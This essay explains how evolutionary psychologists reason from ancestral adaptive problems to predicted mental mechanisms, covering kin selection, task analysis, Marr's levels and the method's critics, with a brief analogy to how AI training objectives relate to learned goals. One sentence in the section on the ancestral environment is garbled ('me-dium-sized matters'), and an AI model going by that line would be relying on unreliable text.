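# Predicting evolved psychological mechanisms from selection pressures, and AI goals from training objectives

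## Adaptation, fitness and the two directions of inference

Evolutionary psychology studies the human mind as a product of natural selection. Its practitioners hold that the brain contains many psychological mechanisms, which are procedures that take in certain information and produce judgements, motives or behaviour. They think these mechanisms exist because they helped human ancestors solve problems that affected how many descendants they left. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and David Buss and the anthropologist John Tooby did much to found the approach in the 1980s. They proposed that researchers work out what problems ancestral humans faced, derive what a mind would need to solve them, then test living people for it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers reason in a similar way, from the process that trains an AI system to the goals the system will have.

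### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists variation, inheritance and selection as the three ingredients of Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection. Animals of the same species differ, their offspring inherit some of those differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Where nuts are the main food, finches whose beaks crack nuts well are more likely to survive and breed, and their young tend to have the same beak. Over many generations, that beak shape spreads through the population. This process requires no foresight. Some giraffes happened to have slightly longer necks, ate better because they could reach higher leaves, and left more young.

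Survival matters to selection only insofar as it leads to reproduction. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) give the example of a neural circuit that makes mothers risk death to save their children. The circuit shortens the average life of mothers who have it, but it will still spread if those mothers leave more descendants on average. Darwin used the term sexual selection for selection through competition for mates. It explains features such as bright plumage, which attracts mates but may also alert predators.

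Fitness, in its older sense, is success in producing offspring. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton widened the idea. Relatives share genes, so a gene that leads its bearer to help a sister raise children can spread through the sister's children, who may well carry the same gene. Inclusive fitness therefore adds together an individual's own reproduction and the effects of that individual's actions on the reproduction of relatives, with each effect multiplied by the degree of relatedness, r. Between full siblings r is 1/2, and between first cousins it is 1/8. Selection favours an act of help when

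rb > c

where b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper gives up. Suppose that helping costs one child and gives the relative three more. Helping a full sister then pays, since 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1. Helping a first cousin does not, since 3 × 1/8 is only 0.375. Parental care is one case of the same rule, as Buss and colleagues point out, because children too are kin who carry copies of their parents' genes.

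The number of children an animal actually has is only a rough guide to fitness in either sense, because lightning may kill a well-designed animal before it breeds. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, therefore assign fitness to designs and define it as a design's expected outcome.

### Adaptations and by-products

An adaptive problem is a recurrent condition in a species' past whose solution affected reproduction. Detecting predators is one, and so is telling relatives from strangers. Algebra is not, however useful it may be now. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped to solve such a problem. Tooby and Cosmides give a definition in four parts:

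1. An adaptation is a set of characteristics that recurs in each generation and develops from the interaction of genes with stable features of the environment.
2. Its genetic basis became established in the species over evolutionary time.
3. This happened because the characteristics interacted with some recurring feature of the environment, the adaptive problem.
4. That interaction spread the genetic basis better than the alternative designs in the population at the time did.

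The fourth part requires only that a design did better, on average, than the rivals that actually existed during the period of selection. It need not work every time or be the best design imaginable. A fear of snakes can be an adaptation even though snakebites still kill people every year.

Buss and colleagues give several reasons why selection often fails to produce the best design. It can work only on variants that arise. Cattle breeders, for example, would profit from cows that bore mostly female calves, but every attempt to breed them has failed, presumably because cattle lack the necessary genetic variation. Each intermediate step must also be an improvement, so selection may not reach a better design if the path to it passes through a worse one. Selection is also slow, which is why hedgehogs still roll into a ball when a car approaches. Reasoning from a problem to its solution can therefore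 go wrong, because selection may never have reached the solution that looks good on paper.

Not all traits are adaptations. A by-product is a trait that exists because it accompanies an adaptation, without having helped anyone to reproduce. The belly button is a by-product of the umbilical cord, which fed the fetus. Bones are white because they contain calcium, which makes them strong, but the colour itself had no benefit. Other traits are noise, random variation that neither helps nor harms. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the human mind belongs in each category, though both sides accept the categories themselves. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that by-products far outnumber adaptations among the traits that interest psychologists.

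Biologists distinguish adaptations from other traits by looking for what George Williams, in a 1966 book, called special design, a fit between trait and problem that is too precise, economical and reliable to be an accident. Cosmides and Tooby compare this with recognising a television. Its antenna, picture tube and many other parts work together to turn broadcast signals into images, and it has almost no features that would make it good at cooking. Each further feature that suits the problem makes chance, or an unrelated origin, a less likely explanation.

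### Why a trait evolved and how it works

People's taste for sugar has two correct explanations. One is that receptors on the tongue respond to sugar and trigger brain activity that people experience as pleasure. The other is that ancestors who enjoyed sweet things ate more ripe fruit, which was nourishing and often scarce, and so left more descendants. Biologists call the first kind of explanation proximate, because it concerns the immediate causes of behaviour, and the second ultimate, because it concerns causes that operated over evolutionary time. The two are compatible, and a complete account needs both.

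Tooby and Cosmides trace much bad reasoning to the belief that evolution's "goal" must also be the organism's goal. In their view, organisms carry out the programs they have inherited and do not strive for fitness as such. For example, someone who eats a doughnut is satisfying a taste that spread because of its effect on reproduction, not trying to have grandchildren. Buss argues that organisms could hardly do otherwise, because the effect of a choice on fitness becomes known only generations later, when the one who made the choice can no longer use the information.

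An adaptation may therefore now do harm. The taste for sugar and fat helped people when both were scarce, but it harms them where fast food is easy to get. This is why biologists distinguish "adaptation", which refers to a trait's history, from "adaptive", which refers to its present effects.

### The ancestral environment

If past conditions shaped adaptations, a researcher needs to describe those conditions. They are usually called the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", or ancestral environment for short. Tooby and Cosmides define this as a statistical composite of all the properties of past environments that bore on a given adaptation, each weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness. They insist that it is "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". The composite can include very specific facts, such as their example of a kangaroo rat that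 runs a higher risk from shrikes under a full moon than under a new one in certain weeks of the winter.

Each adaptation therefore has its own ancestral environment. The vertebrate eye's includes daylight conditions that stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years. Cosmides and Tooby estimate that the ancestral environment for human fathers' habit of feeding their children, which is unusual among mammals, goes back only about two million years. When evolutionary psychologists speak loosely of "the" human ancestral environment, they mean the long period when people lived by hunting and gathering, before farming began some 10,000 years ago.

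Critics have doubted both that this period deserves such weight and that anyone can know enough about it. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* objects that strong selection can change a good deal in that time. Tooby and Cosmides mention one such change, the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk, but regard it as a minor exception. Keeping a single enzyme active into adulthood is indeed a much smaller change than evolving a new mental faculty, but existing faculties might have shifted without any new one appearing.

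The doubt about knowledge seems to me-dium-sized matters of physics hardly at all: light, chemistry and parasites have left plenty of evidence.

The physical conditions our ancestors lived in are fairly easy to reconstruct, but their social conditions are much harder because social life does not fossilise. Ancestors certainly had to find mates and care for children, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this description is too general to be much use for deriving a specific mechanism.

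### Backward and forward inference

Backward inference runs from an observed trait to the selection pressure that may have produced it. For example, many women feel sick, vomit and develop aversions to certain foods in the first three months of pregnancy. In 1992 Margie Profet started from this well-known trait and argued that it is an adaptation. She proposed that natural foods contain toxins, that the embryo is most vulnerable to them in those months, and that a mother's aversion to such foods protects the embryo.

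Forward inference starts from a selection pressure and predicts a mechanism that nobody has yet observed. In 1992, Irwin Silverman and Marion Eals assumed that women did most of the plant gathering among human ancestors. Efficient gatherers have to remember where many plants grow, so they expected women to remember the locations of objects better than men, although psychologists had usually found that men did better on spatial tests. They designed new tests, with objects in a complex array or around a room, and women recalled more of the objects and placed them more accurately. The prediction could have failed, which counts in its favour. The result does not establish that gathering was the cause, since a difference in upbringing might produce the same scores.

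Philosophers of biology often call the forward direction "adaptive thinking" and the backward direction "reverse engineering", as in Driscoll's (2015) *Neither Adaptive Thinking nor Reverse Engineering*. Tooby and Cosmides, however, use "reverse engineering" for the study of adaptations as a whole. Researchers also combine the two directions. Once Profet had proposed toxins as the selection pressure, researchers could reason forward to details not yet examined, such as which foods should cause the strongest aversion.

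Forward inference may lead researchers to mechanisms "that no one had thought to look for", as Cosmides and Tooby put it. A researcher who starts with a trait, by contrast, can nearly always imagine a past use for it, and critics have long accused the field of telling stories that no evidence could refute. Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) contest this charge in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*. Forward inference offers some protection against it, because a prediction made before the test can fail. But such a prediction depends on a correct description of the past, and Cosmides and Tooby concede that there are often several ways to solve the same problem. They narrow the possibilities by a procedure they call task analysis.

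### How the field formed

During the 1970s, sociobiologists, most prominently Edward O. Wilson in *Sociobiology* (1975), began to explain social behaviour such as altruism by natural selection. Cosmides and Tooby instead used natural selection to explain the psychological mechanisms that produce behaviour. In papers from 1987 onwards, they argued that selection cannot act on behaviour directly, since parents pass on genes for these mechanisms and not the behaviour itself. Experimental studies of such mechanisms in humans, by Cosmides and by Buss, followed in 1989. *The Adapted Mind* (1992), which Cosmides and Tooby edited with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, brought the programme wide attention.

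In a 1992 study, Buss and his colleagues reasoned that a man risks raising another man's child, while a woman risks losing her partner's resources to a rival. They predicted that sexual infidelity would therefore upset men more and emotional infidelity would upset women more. When they asked people in the United States, Europe and Asia which would upset them more, an average of 51% of men chose sexual infidelity, compared with 22% of women. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but nearly half of the men chose emotional infidelity, and other psychologists have disputed that evolution explains the difference between the sexes.

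### Training objectives and goals in AI

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the model produces outputs and a training objective scores them. The standard method of adjustment, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the score, moves all the parameters a small step in the better direction, and repeats this many times. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which the score, now called reward, may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote works. Researchers usually use "goal" to mean an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, including ones absent from training.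 Some reserve the word for an outcome that the model represents internally and uses to choose its actions. Under either definition, the goal is not simply the training objective, just as the doughnut eater's goal is not reproduction. Developers know the objective because they chose it, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Some researchers therefore try to infer from the objective what goals training is likely to produce.

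## From an adaptive problem to a predicted mechanism by task analysis

Task analysis specifies what any mechanism must do to solve a given adaptive problem with the information available. Researchers use it to get from the claim that our ancestors faced a problem to the prediction that people have a mechanism with particular features. In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) set out this reasoning and closed with six guidelines for applying it. One of their main examples is help between relatives.

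### The six guidelines

1. Start from evolutionary theory and use it to describe a problem that the human mind had to solve. For help between relatives, the theory is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, and the problem is to help when the rule favours it and to hold back when it does not.
2. Work out how the problem would have appeared to people living as hunter-gatherers. An evolved mechanism can use only the information that those conditions offered. Nobody can see another person's genes, so a mechanism for recognising a brother has to rely on something perceptible that usually went with being a brother, such as growing up in the same household.
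3. Combine the problem with what is known about those conditions, and list every piece of information processing that a solution requires. Cosmides and Tooby call the result a computational theory, a term they take from the vision scientist David Marr.
4. Ask whether there are features that any mechanism capable of solving the problem must have, then build candidate models of the mechanism. Each candidate must be able, at least in principle, to do the whole job.
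5. Eliminate candidates by experiment and field observation. The researcher should end up with a tested model and a description of the information it responds to.
6. Compare the model with how people behave today. If growing up together is the cue to kinship, for example, unrelated children who share a home should come to treat one another as siblings.

Cosmides and Tooby complain that many researchers jump from the first guideline to the last, looking for a match between evolutionary theory and modern behaviour. But the same mechanism can produce different behaviour in different circumstances, so a mismatch may only mean that circumstances have changed.

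### What a mind needs in order to help kin

When an act of help costs the helper one child and gives the relative three, Hamilton's rule favours helping a full sister but not a first cousin. To behave in this way, a person needs:

- a way of telling relatives from other people
- a way of telling close relatives from distant ones
- an estimate of what the help will cost the helper
- an estimate of what the relative will gain
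- a decision rule that combines all of these and leads to help only when the gain, discounted for relatedness, exceeds the cost.

The information is worth having because it lets a person help sisters without also helping cousins. Suppose someone meets sisters and cousins in need equally often. Helping a sister brings a net gain of 0.5 (1.5 − 1), and helping a cousin brings a net loss of 0.625 (1 − 0.375). A person who helps both loses 0.0625 per occasion on average, and a person who never helps breaks even. A person who can tell sisters from cousins and helps only sisters gains 0.25 per occasion on average.

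Cosmides and Tooby's further claim that selection cannot favour a program that violates Hamilton's rule seems too strong. If the benefit rises from three children to four, someone who helps both sisters and cousins gains 0.25 per occasion on average, even though helping a cousin still violates the rule. Someone who helped only sisters would gain 0.5, but helping both could still spread through a population in which the better design never arose. Task analysis can thus show what a good solution requires, but concluding that people have one takes a further assumption.

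A mind also has to use its knowledge of kinship differently in different activities. People do well to help relatives and ask them first for help, but also to avoid sex with them and keep away from them when contagiously ill. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs specialised rules for each activity, because a single instruction to maximise fitness would give people no usable guidance when they have to choose. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) extend this conclusion to perhaps thousands of built-in concepts, including mother, cheater and snake. The kin example supports at most a built-in way of identifying kin, and each further concept would need its own task analysis.

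Even a sound task analysis leaves more than one mechanism possible, because evolutionary theory, as Cosmides and Tooby concede, "does not uniquely specify" which program performs a given function. One species may recognise kin by comparing their looks or smell with its own, while another treats whoever it grew up with as kin, and Hamilton's rule is compatible with both. A researcher can therefore predict that people respond to some cue that accompanied kinship among their ancestors, but has to find out by experiment which one. Cosmides and Tooby expect the search to be short, because few cues would have been reliable and accessible enough. Lewis, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary Psychology: A How-To Guide*, list four kinds of cue for siblings alone: living together, seeing one's own mother nurse the newborn, the words people use for relatives, and physical resemblance.

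### Buss's hierarchy, from theory to prediction

In 1995 Buss divided the field's claims into four levels, from the most general to the most specific. Lewis and colleagues illustrate them with kinship:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | The principles of natural selection | Genes that promote their own replication become more common |
| Middle-level theory | Those principles applied to one area of life | Kin selection: help can evolve where rb > c |
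| Hypothesis | A proposed mechanism | Seeing one's mother nurse a newborn raises one's estimate of relatedness to that child |
| Prediction | The expected result of a test | Older siblings who saw this will be more altruistic towards the younger child |

A failed test does not count equally against every level. Costello and colleagues give the example of a middle-level theory, the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of parental investment, which states that the sex that invests more in offspring will be choosier about mates, while the other sex competes for access to them. Females invest more in most species, but in some pipefish and seahorses the males do. The theory implies that these males will be the choosier sex, and they are. Costello and colleagues say that the opposite result would have refuted it.

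After other failures, researchers revise only the hypothesis and keep the more general theory above it. Buss and a colleague at first expected that spreading rumours of a rival's promiscuity would put off potential mates in every context. Later work indicated that women can use the tactic effectively when men want a long-term partner, but that it may make the rival more attractive to men who want a brief affair. Costello and colleagues defend such revisions with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. They argue that middle-level theories form a "protective belt" around the general theory, and that researchers may revise these middle-level theories so long as the revisions lead to new findings.

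A researcher who can always revise a hypothesis never has to abandon it. A useful check from Costello and colleagues is to ask whether the hypothesis could still be true if the prediction failed. By this standard, the hypothesis that people have some mechanism for estimating relatedness is very hard to refute, because when one cue fails, researchers can try others. The more specific claim that people use seeing their mother nurse a newborn as a cue to relatedness is much easier to refute.

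### Advice for researchers

In their guide for psychologists with no training in evolutionary biology, Lewis and colleagues accept both forward and backward inference as starting points. But when a researcher works backwards from a trait to a possible selection pressure, they say the explanation "remains a speculation" until the researcher derives new predictions from that pressure.

They suggest looking for adaptive problems beyond those, such as finding food, that people had to solve to survive and reproduce. Solving other problems, such as detecting a partner's infidelity, was not strictly necessary but still raised fitness.

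Lewis and colleagues used a computer simulation to show that selection can respond to a danger most individuals never meet. Each simulated individual ran a 0.02% risk of being murdered each year, which comes to less than 1% over a lifetime. They then gave 1% of the population a mutation that made its bearers immune to murder. It spread to over 99% of the population in 57% of runs, whereas a mutation with no effect died out in every run. But few real mutations could give complete protection with no drawbacks, and even this one failed to spread that widely in 43% of runs.

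Once researchers have identified an adaptive problem, they should ask what cues a mechanism would need to detect to solve it, how it would need to process them, and what thoughts, feelings and behaviour it would need to produce. Considering how a response would have helped or harmed our ancestors in different situations can then suggest when the mechanism should respond more strongly. For example, Al-Shawaf and Lewis reasoned that hungry people have more to gain from eating and should therefore be less easily disgusted. As predicted, they found that people who had eaten their fill felt more disgust. The result fits their reasoning, but someone might have guessed it from experience without knowing about natural selection.

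Lewis and colleagues also want researchers to predict what a mechanism will not respond to. If disgust evolved to prevent infection, rotting meat and open sores should provoke it, but a harsh noise should not, however unpleasant. This selectivity is better evidence of design than a response to the predicted triggers alone.

### The inference as five premises

The whole inference, from a past problem to an evolved mechanism, depends on five premises. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

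1. **The problem existed as described.** This needs evidence about the past that does not come from the trait itself, such as fossils, tools, ancient soils, the behaviour of other primates and stable facts of biology. In the kin example, ancestors must have lived among relatives of different degrees and had regular chances to help them at some cost. They almost certainly did, but the size of the costs and benefits is much harder to establish.
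2. **Selection could and did respond to it.** The relevant traits must have varied and been heritable, the pressure must have been strong and lasting enough, and there must have been a path of successive improvements to a solution. Genetics, simulations and related species that faced the same problem can all provide evidence.
3. **Any solution needs certain design features.** This needs an argument or a simulation showing that mechanisms without those features fail, or do clearly worse, when they have only the information available to ancestors.
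4. **Rival hypotheses do not predict those features.** Researchers have to work out what other adaptations, by-products, general learning and local custom would each lead one to expect, then find a test on which they differ.
5. **Researchers find the features when they test for them.** Ordinary psychological experiments and surveys can show this, preferably with different methods and in several cultures.

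The first three premises yield the prediction, and the last two determine how much a test supports the evolutionary explanation. Moderate doubts about each premise compound. If a researcher gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true, assuming those before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

Evolutionary psychologists often support the second premise by pointing out that only natural selection is known to build complex, well-functioning mechanisms. *Making Sense of the Relationship Between Adaptive Thinking and Heuristics* (Matsumoto, 2021) explains why the philosopher Matthew Rellihan considers this insufficient. Even if selection built the mind, people might not have been able to predict the result from the adaptive problems alone. Rellihan pictures evolution as movement across a landscape, where each location is a combination of traits and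 its height is the fitness of that combination. Selection pushes a population uphill, so if there is only one peak, the population will reach it from any starting point. If there are many, the peak it reaches depends on where it started, because selection will not take it down through a valley to a higher one.

The number of peaks depends on how much the value of one trait depends on others. In a mathematical model by Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin, a system of 100 parts that all affect one another has about 10²⁸ peaks. A system of 1,024 parts has about 10⁴⁸, even if each part depends on only one other. Rellihan concludes that nobody can predict where a population will end up without knowing its starting point and the stages in between.

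These numbers are weaker evidence against task analysis than they seem, because the model assigns fitness values at random, and those of real organisms are probably more orderly. More importantly, task analysis does not have to predict which peak a population will climb, only a feature that all the workable solutions share, such as sensitivity to some cue of kinship. Rellihan's argument still has force, because a population may be stuck on a peak where the problem remains unsolved, and because the more detailed the predicted feature is, the less likely it is that every solution has it.

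Cosmides and Tooby model their argument for the third premise on one from linguistics. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky worked out what speakers of English must be able to do, and showed that the simple learning mechanisms favoured by behaviourist psychologists could not do it. His proof covered only a particular class of mechanisms, but many psychologists concluded that no general-purpose mechanism could learn a grammar. Language models now write grammatical English after general-purpose training on text, with no rules of grammar built in, although they are trained on far more text than any child hears. Someone who argues that every solution needs a certain feature may be overlooking a solution that nobody has thought of yet.

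The fourth premise raises the question of what counts as a rival explanation. Cosmides and Tooby deny that "people learn it" is one, because everyone agrees that people learn and the dispute is about which mechanisms they learn with. They are right that an appeal to learning predicts nothing if it doesn't specify a mechanism. But a specific learning mechanism, such as a general tendency to grow fond of familiar people, is a real rival, and it predicts much of the same kindness to siblings. Lewis and colleagues point out that a cultural explanation conflicts with an evolutionary hypothesis only where the two lead to different predictions about the immediate causes of behaviour.

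Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment can show that a mechanism exists and works as predicted, but cannot directly show that it evolved by selection. Conway and Schaller, in *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories*, attribute much of the scepticism about evolutionary psychology to the extra inference needed to conclude that a mechanism evolved. To support that inference, Costello and colleagues recommend combining evidence from different cultures, child development and other species. They also note that experiments can still refute a hypothesis, since a mechanism that does not exist cannot have evolved.

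### Discovery and justification

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, the evidence that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and then confirm it in the laboratory. Some defenders of evolutionary psychology argue that forward inference belongs to discovery, and that critics have judged it by the standards of justification.

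The philosopher Edouard Machery, whose view Matsumoto discusses, calls forward inference a "forward-looking heuristic", a rule of thumb for finding psychological traits. Researchers can also combine it with backward inference to predict something new about a known trait, which Machery calls the bootstrap strategy. The philosopher Andrew Goldfinch thinks that evolutionary psychologists need only make conditional claims that if a trait is an adaptation for a certain problem, it should have a certain form and researchers should observe certain effects. In his view, they can leave it to other fields to establish whether the trait is such an adaptation.

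This defence works better for some conclusions than for others. Experiments can provide nearly all the evidence that people have a certain mechanism, so a mistaken view of the past may only waste effort. But the claim that the mechanism evolved to solve a certain problem also needs evidence about the past. And if people have to rely on a prediction before anyone can test it, only the first three premises support it.

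Matsumoto argues that the source of a hypothesis matters even when the hypothesis can be tested, because a hypothesis from an unreliable source needs stronger evidence. For example, suppose a test result is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A hypothesis that began with a 50% chance of being true rises to 80%, but one that began with a 10% chance rises only to about 31%. Raising the second hypothesis to 80% would require a result that is 36 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

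Matsumoto is also sceptical of the bootstrap strategy, because reasoning about the past adds nothing if the final test only confirms the behaviour that first suggested the selection pressure. As Machery describes it, the strategy requires something new, so the objection applies to research that fails to meet this condition, not to the strategy itself.

A heuristic can also bias the search for evidence. Matsumoto takes an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who examined Trivers's theory of parent-offspring conflict. The theory makes it natural to expect a struggle over weaning, since the mother gains by saving resources for later young while the current one gains by taking more. Griffiths considers the evidence for such a struggle very weak. He cites Patrick Bateson's 1994 review of studies in various species that found no aggression at weaning. In some studies the young stopped feeding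 voluntarily, and in others mother and young signalled to each other to coordinate the change. According to Matsumoto, researchers have largely underappreciated these findings.

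## Marr's computational level and the step from function to mechanism

The third premise is that any mechanism able to solve a given adaptive problem must have certain features. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) defend it in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* with ideas from David Marr, the vision scientist whose term "computational theory" they adopted. Marr thought that studying only neurons could not explain perception, just as studying only feathers could not explain how birds fly, because understanding the shape of a wing also requires some knowledge of aerodynamics.

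### Marr's three levels

According to Marr, a full explanation of any device that processes information describes it at three levels:

1. **Computational theory:** what the device computes, and why that computation suits the task.
2. **Representation and algorithm:** how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure leads from one to the other.
3. **Hardware implementation:** what physical parts carry out the procedure.

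His example is a supermarket cash register. It computes a sum, and the bill will be the same whether it uses decimal or binary numbers, gears or a silicon chip. But why does it add the prices, when it could multiply them? Marr's answer is that people's ideas of a fair bill match the rules of addition:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a basket leaves the bill unchanged (2 + 0 = 2).
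- The order in which the cashier takes the goods makes no difference (2 + 3 = 3 + 2).
- Customers who sort their goods into two piles and pay for each separately spend the same in total ((2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4)).
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its cost (2 + (−2) = 0).

Other operations break these rules. If the register multiplied prices, one free item would make the whole basket free. If it subtracted each price from 100, customers would pay less the more they bought, and the shop would owe money to anyone who bought more than $100 of goods.

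### From optics to natural selection

Marr mainly wanted to explain how people see solid objects when the image on the retina is flat. As someone walks around a square table, the tabletop forms a trapezoid on the retina that changes shape with every step, yet the person sees an unchanging square. The image alone cannot explain this, because many different objects could produce it. For example, a one-metre-tall child ten metres away takes up as much of the visual field as a two-metre adult twenty metres away. Any system that judges size from an image therefore needs some information or assumption about distance.

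In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) illustrate this with psychologist Roger Shepard's drawing of two identical monsters in a corridor. The monster nearer the vanishing point looks farther away and therefore larger, even to people who know the two are the same size.

This is a strong case for the third premise, because the need for information about distance follows from geometry and applies to any eye or camera. Marr called the facts about the world that make such a problem solvable "constraints", and he considered finding them the critical step in building a computational theory.

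For social behaviour, Cosmides and Tooby look to natural selection for the constraints that Marr found in optics, with Hamilton's rule as their main example. But Hamilton's rule only defines which answer is right, whereas facts about light help a visual system to reach the right answer. Cosmides and Tooby recognise this and also ask what information ancestors had. The closest counterpart to Marr's optics is thus a regularity of ancestral life, such as the fact that children who grew up with the same mother were usually siblings. Researchers have to infer what social life was like 100,000 years ago, whereas anyone can check the geometry of light today, so for social mechanisms the third premise can be no more secure than the first.

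An incomplete description of the problem can also leave features of the solution unexplained. Cosmides and Tooby point out that most cash registers have a drawer that locks between sales and a second paper record that the clerk cannot alter. Both features make sense given the risk of cheating, which the rules of addition do not cover. Cosmides and Tooby regard shopping as a form of exchange for mutual benefit, an ancient activity. Mathematical models indicate that such exchange cannot evolve unless individuals can detect and exclude cheats. Cosmides and Tooby call this kind of condition an evolvability constraint.

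### The adequacy test

Cosmides and Tooby test every proposed mechanism by asking whether it could solve the adaptive problem at all. To pass, it must produce the useful behaviour from the information available without also producing harmful behaviour. They expect this test to eliminate whole classes of theory, as they think Chomsky's argument about grammar did.

Cosmides and Tooby argue mainly against the idea that the mind has only general-purpose mechanisms. Suppose such a mind follows the rule "do whatever leads to more grandchildren" and has to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. It cannot live two lives and compare the results. By the time it could count its grandchildren, the meal would be long past, and countless other events would have affected their number. Watching other people would not help much, since their lives differ in many other ways too. One simple error signal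 could not replace the count either, because what counts as an error depends on the activity. For example, the rules for helping kin differ from the rules for having sex with them. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that at least some innate mechanisms must be specialised.

The argument establishes that a learner needs standards of success it can apply soon after acting, and probably several of them, but not that each problem needs its own procedure. An animal born with hunger, pain and a dislike of certain smells could learn a lot about food by one general method, repeating whatever had felt good. Cosmides and Tooby would reply that the dislike of certain smells is specialised innate knowledge. That is fair, but few psychologists would deny that people have some such knowledge. The stronger claim in the same chapter, that selection has produced "a great many" complex and specialised programs, needs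 further evidence.

Cosmides and Tooby also drew on the artificial intelligence programs of the 1980s, which could not move an object or make a simple inference unless programmers had supplied a detailed model of the task. This evidence is now much weaker, because neural networks trained by general methods recognise objects and write working computer programs. But during training these networks receive a score soon after each output, which a mind that judged its behaviour by counting grandchildren would not. Their success therefore fits the claim that learners need a usable standard of success, but counts against the claim that every task needs its own built-in procedure.

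The test also depends on what problem a mechanism has to solve. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) require that a proposed design be able to solve the problems that humans evidently can solve. Pietraszewski and Wertz similarly ask whether a mechanism, if built, would produce the observed behaviour. Neither version requires a claim about the past. But a researcher predicting an unknown ability has to take the standard from an adaptive problem, and so has to assume that human ancestors solved it. Cosmides and Tooby note that every living person descends from an unbroken line of ancestors who reproduced. This guarantees that those ancestors coped with problems such as finding food, but not that they solved every problem whose solution would have been an advantage.

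### One function, many procedures

Cosmides and Tooby believe that very few programs can solve any given adaptive problem. They do not prove this, but they explain that knowing a function is most informative when the function is narrow and there are few ways to perform it. For example, someone who knows that an object plays taped music and is easy to carry during exercise can infer that it has a small case and a place for the tape. If they knew only that an object was a paperweight, they could infer little except that it was heavy.

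Kin recognition falls in between. Early association and physical resemblance could both have identified siblings, but they lead to opposite predictions in unusual families. A mechanism based on early association would classify an adopted child as a sibling and miss a brother who grew up elsewhere. One based on resemblance would tend to do the reverse. A researcher who knows only the function can't predict which result to expect.

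The same uncertainty affects theories of the whole mind. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) describes an alternative he calls the Library Model, in which general-purpose procedures draw on innate stores of specialised information. People might avoid rotten meat because they have a special mechanism for it, or because they apply general-purpose reasoning to an innate belief that foul-smelling things are dangerous. Both designs pass the adequacy test. Samuels argues that the two main arguments for a mind made up of specialised mechanisms give no reason to prefer it to the Library Model.

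Even researchers who agree on the whole theoretical framework can disagree about the mechanism. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, cite competing explanations from evolutionary psychology for why people do better on a reasoning problem when it is presented in certain ways.

### Functional analysis without history

Researchers can also study function without considering how it evolved. William Harvey worked out in the 17th century that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory. In psychology, John Anderson developed a method called rational analysis around 1990. Researchers using it state the goal of a mental ability, describe the environment in which people use that ability, and assume as little as possible about the brain's limits. They then calculate the best possible behaviour and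 compare it with what people do.

Anderson applied this to memory. A good memory should make information easiest to recall when the person is most likely to need it. He and Lael Schooler therefore studied how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, among other sources. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, with the likelihood falling quickly at first and then more slowly. People's recall declines over time in much the same way. This explanation relies on the structure of a modern environment, not on assumptions about hunter-gatherers.

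Evolutionary theory has more to add where the goal is less obvious. Everyone can agree that memory should supply useful information, but what a mechanism for dealing with cousins should achieve is much harder to say. Marr could take the goal of a cash register from his own sense of a fair bill. Cosmides and Tooby argue that such intuitions themselves need explaining, and that evolutionary biology may be the only source of constraints for theories of social thought. Hamilton's rule gives a precise standard for behavior toward relatives, which common sense does not.

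Evolutionary theory also draws attention to past environments. This can change the prediction only if past and present conditions differ in relevant respects. An evolved mechanism may then respond to cues that no longer indicate what they once did, which an analysis of the modern environment alone would miss.

But thinking about the past can also mislead. Nettle and Scott-Phillips criticise the simple view that people become obese because past scarcity left their appetite for sugar and fat unregulated. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that people regulate how much sugar they eat. In Western countries, obesity mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while people who can afford any food they like are more often slim. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer an account in which the availability and predictability of food affect what people eat and how their bodies use it. This fits the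 facts better, but researchers already knew that poorer people were more often obese, so the account still needs new predictions.

### Is all psychology evolutionary?

Nettle and Scott-Phillips argue that even an approach such as Anderson's relies on evolution implicitly. They list five commitments of evolutionary psychology, from the most widely shared to the most distinctive:

1. The mind contains mechanisms.
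2. These mechanisms respond to the environment.
3. They serve functions for the organism.
4. Natural selection explains those functions, and researchers can use it to predict how the mechanisms work.
5. The mechanisms are specialised for particular problems.

A psychologist could reject the fifth commitment and propose a few powerful learning mechanisms, but these would still be products of selection. They argue that even a psychologist who never mentions selection, but claims that vision serves to recognise objects, presupposes that ancestors who recognised objects better left more descendants. Only a psychology without functions would be non-evolutionary, and they find no real example. Even Sigmund Freud's superego, roughly a person's conscience, has the function of helping people to live together.

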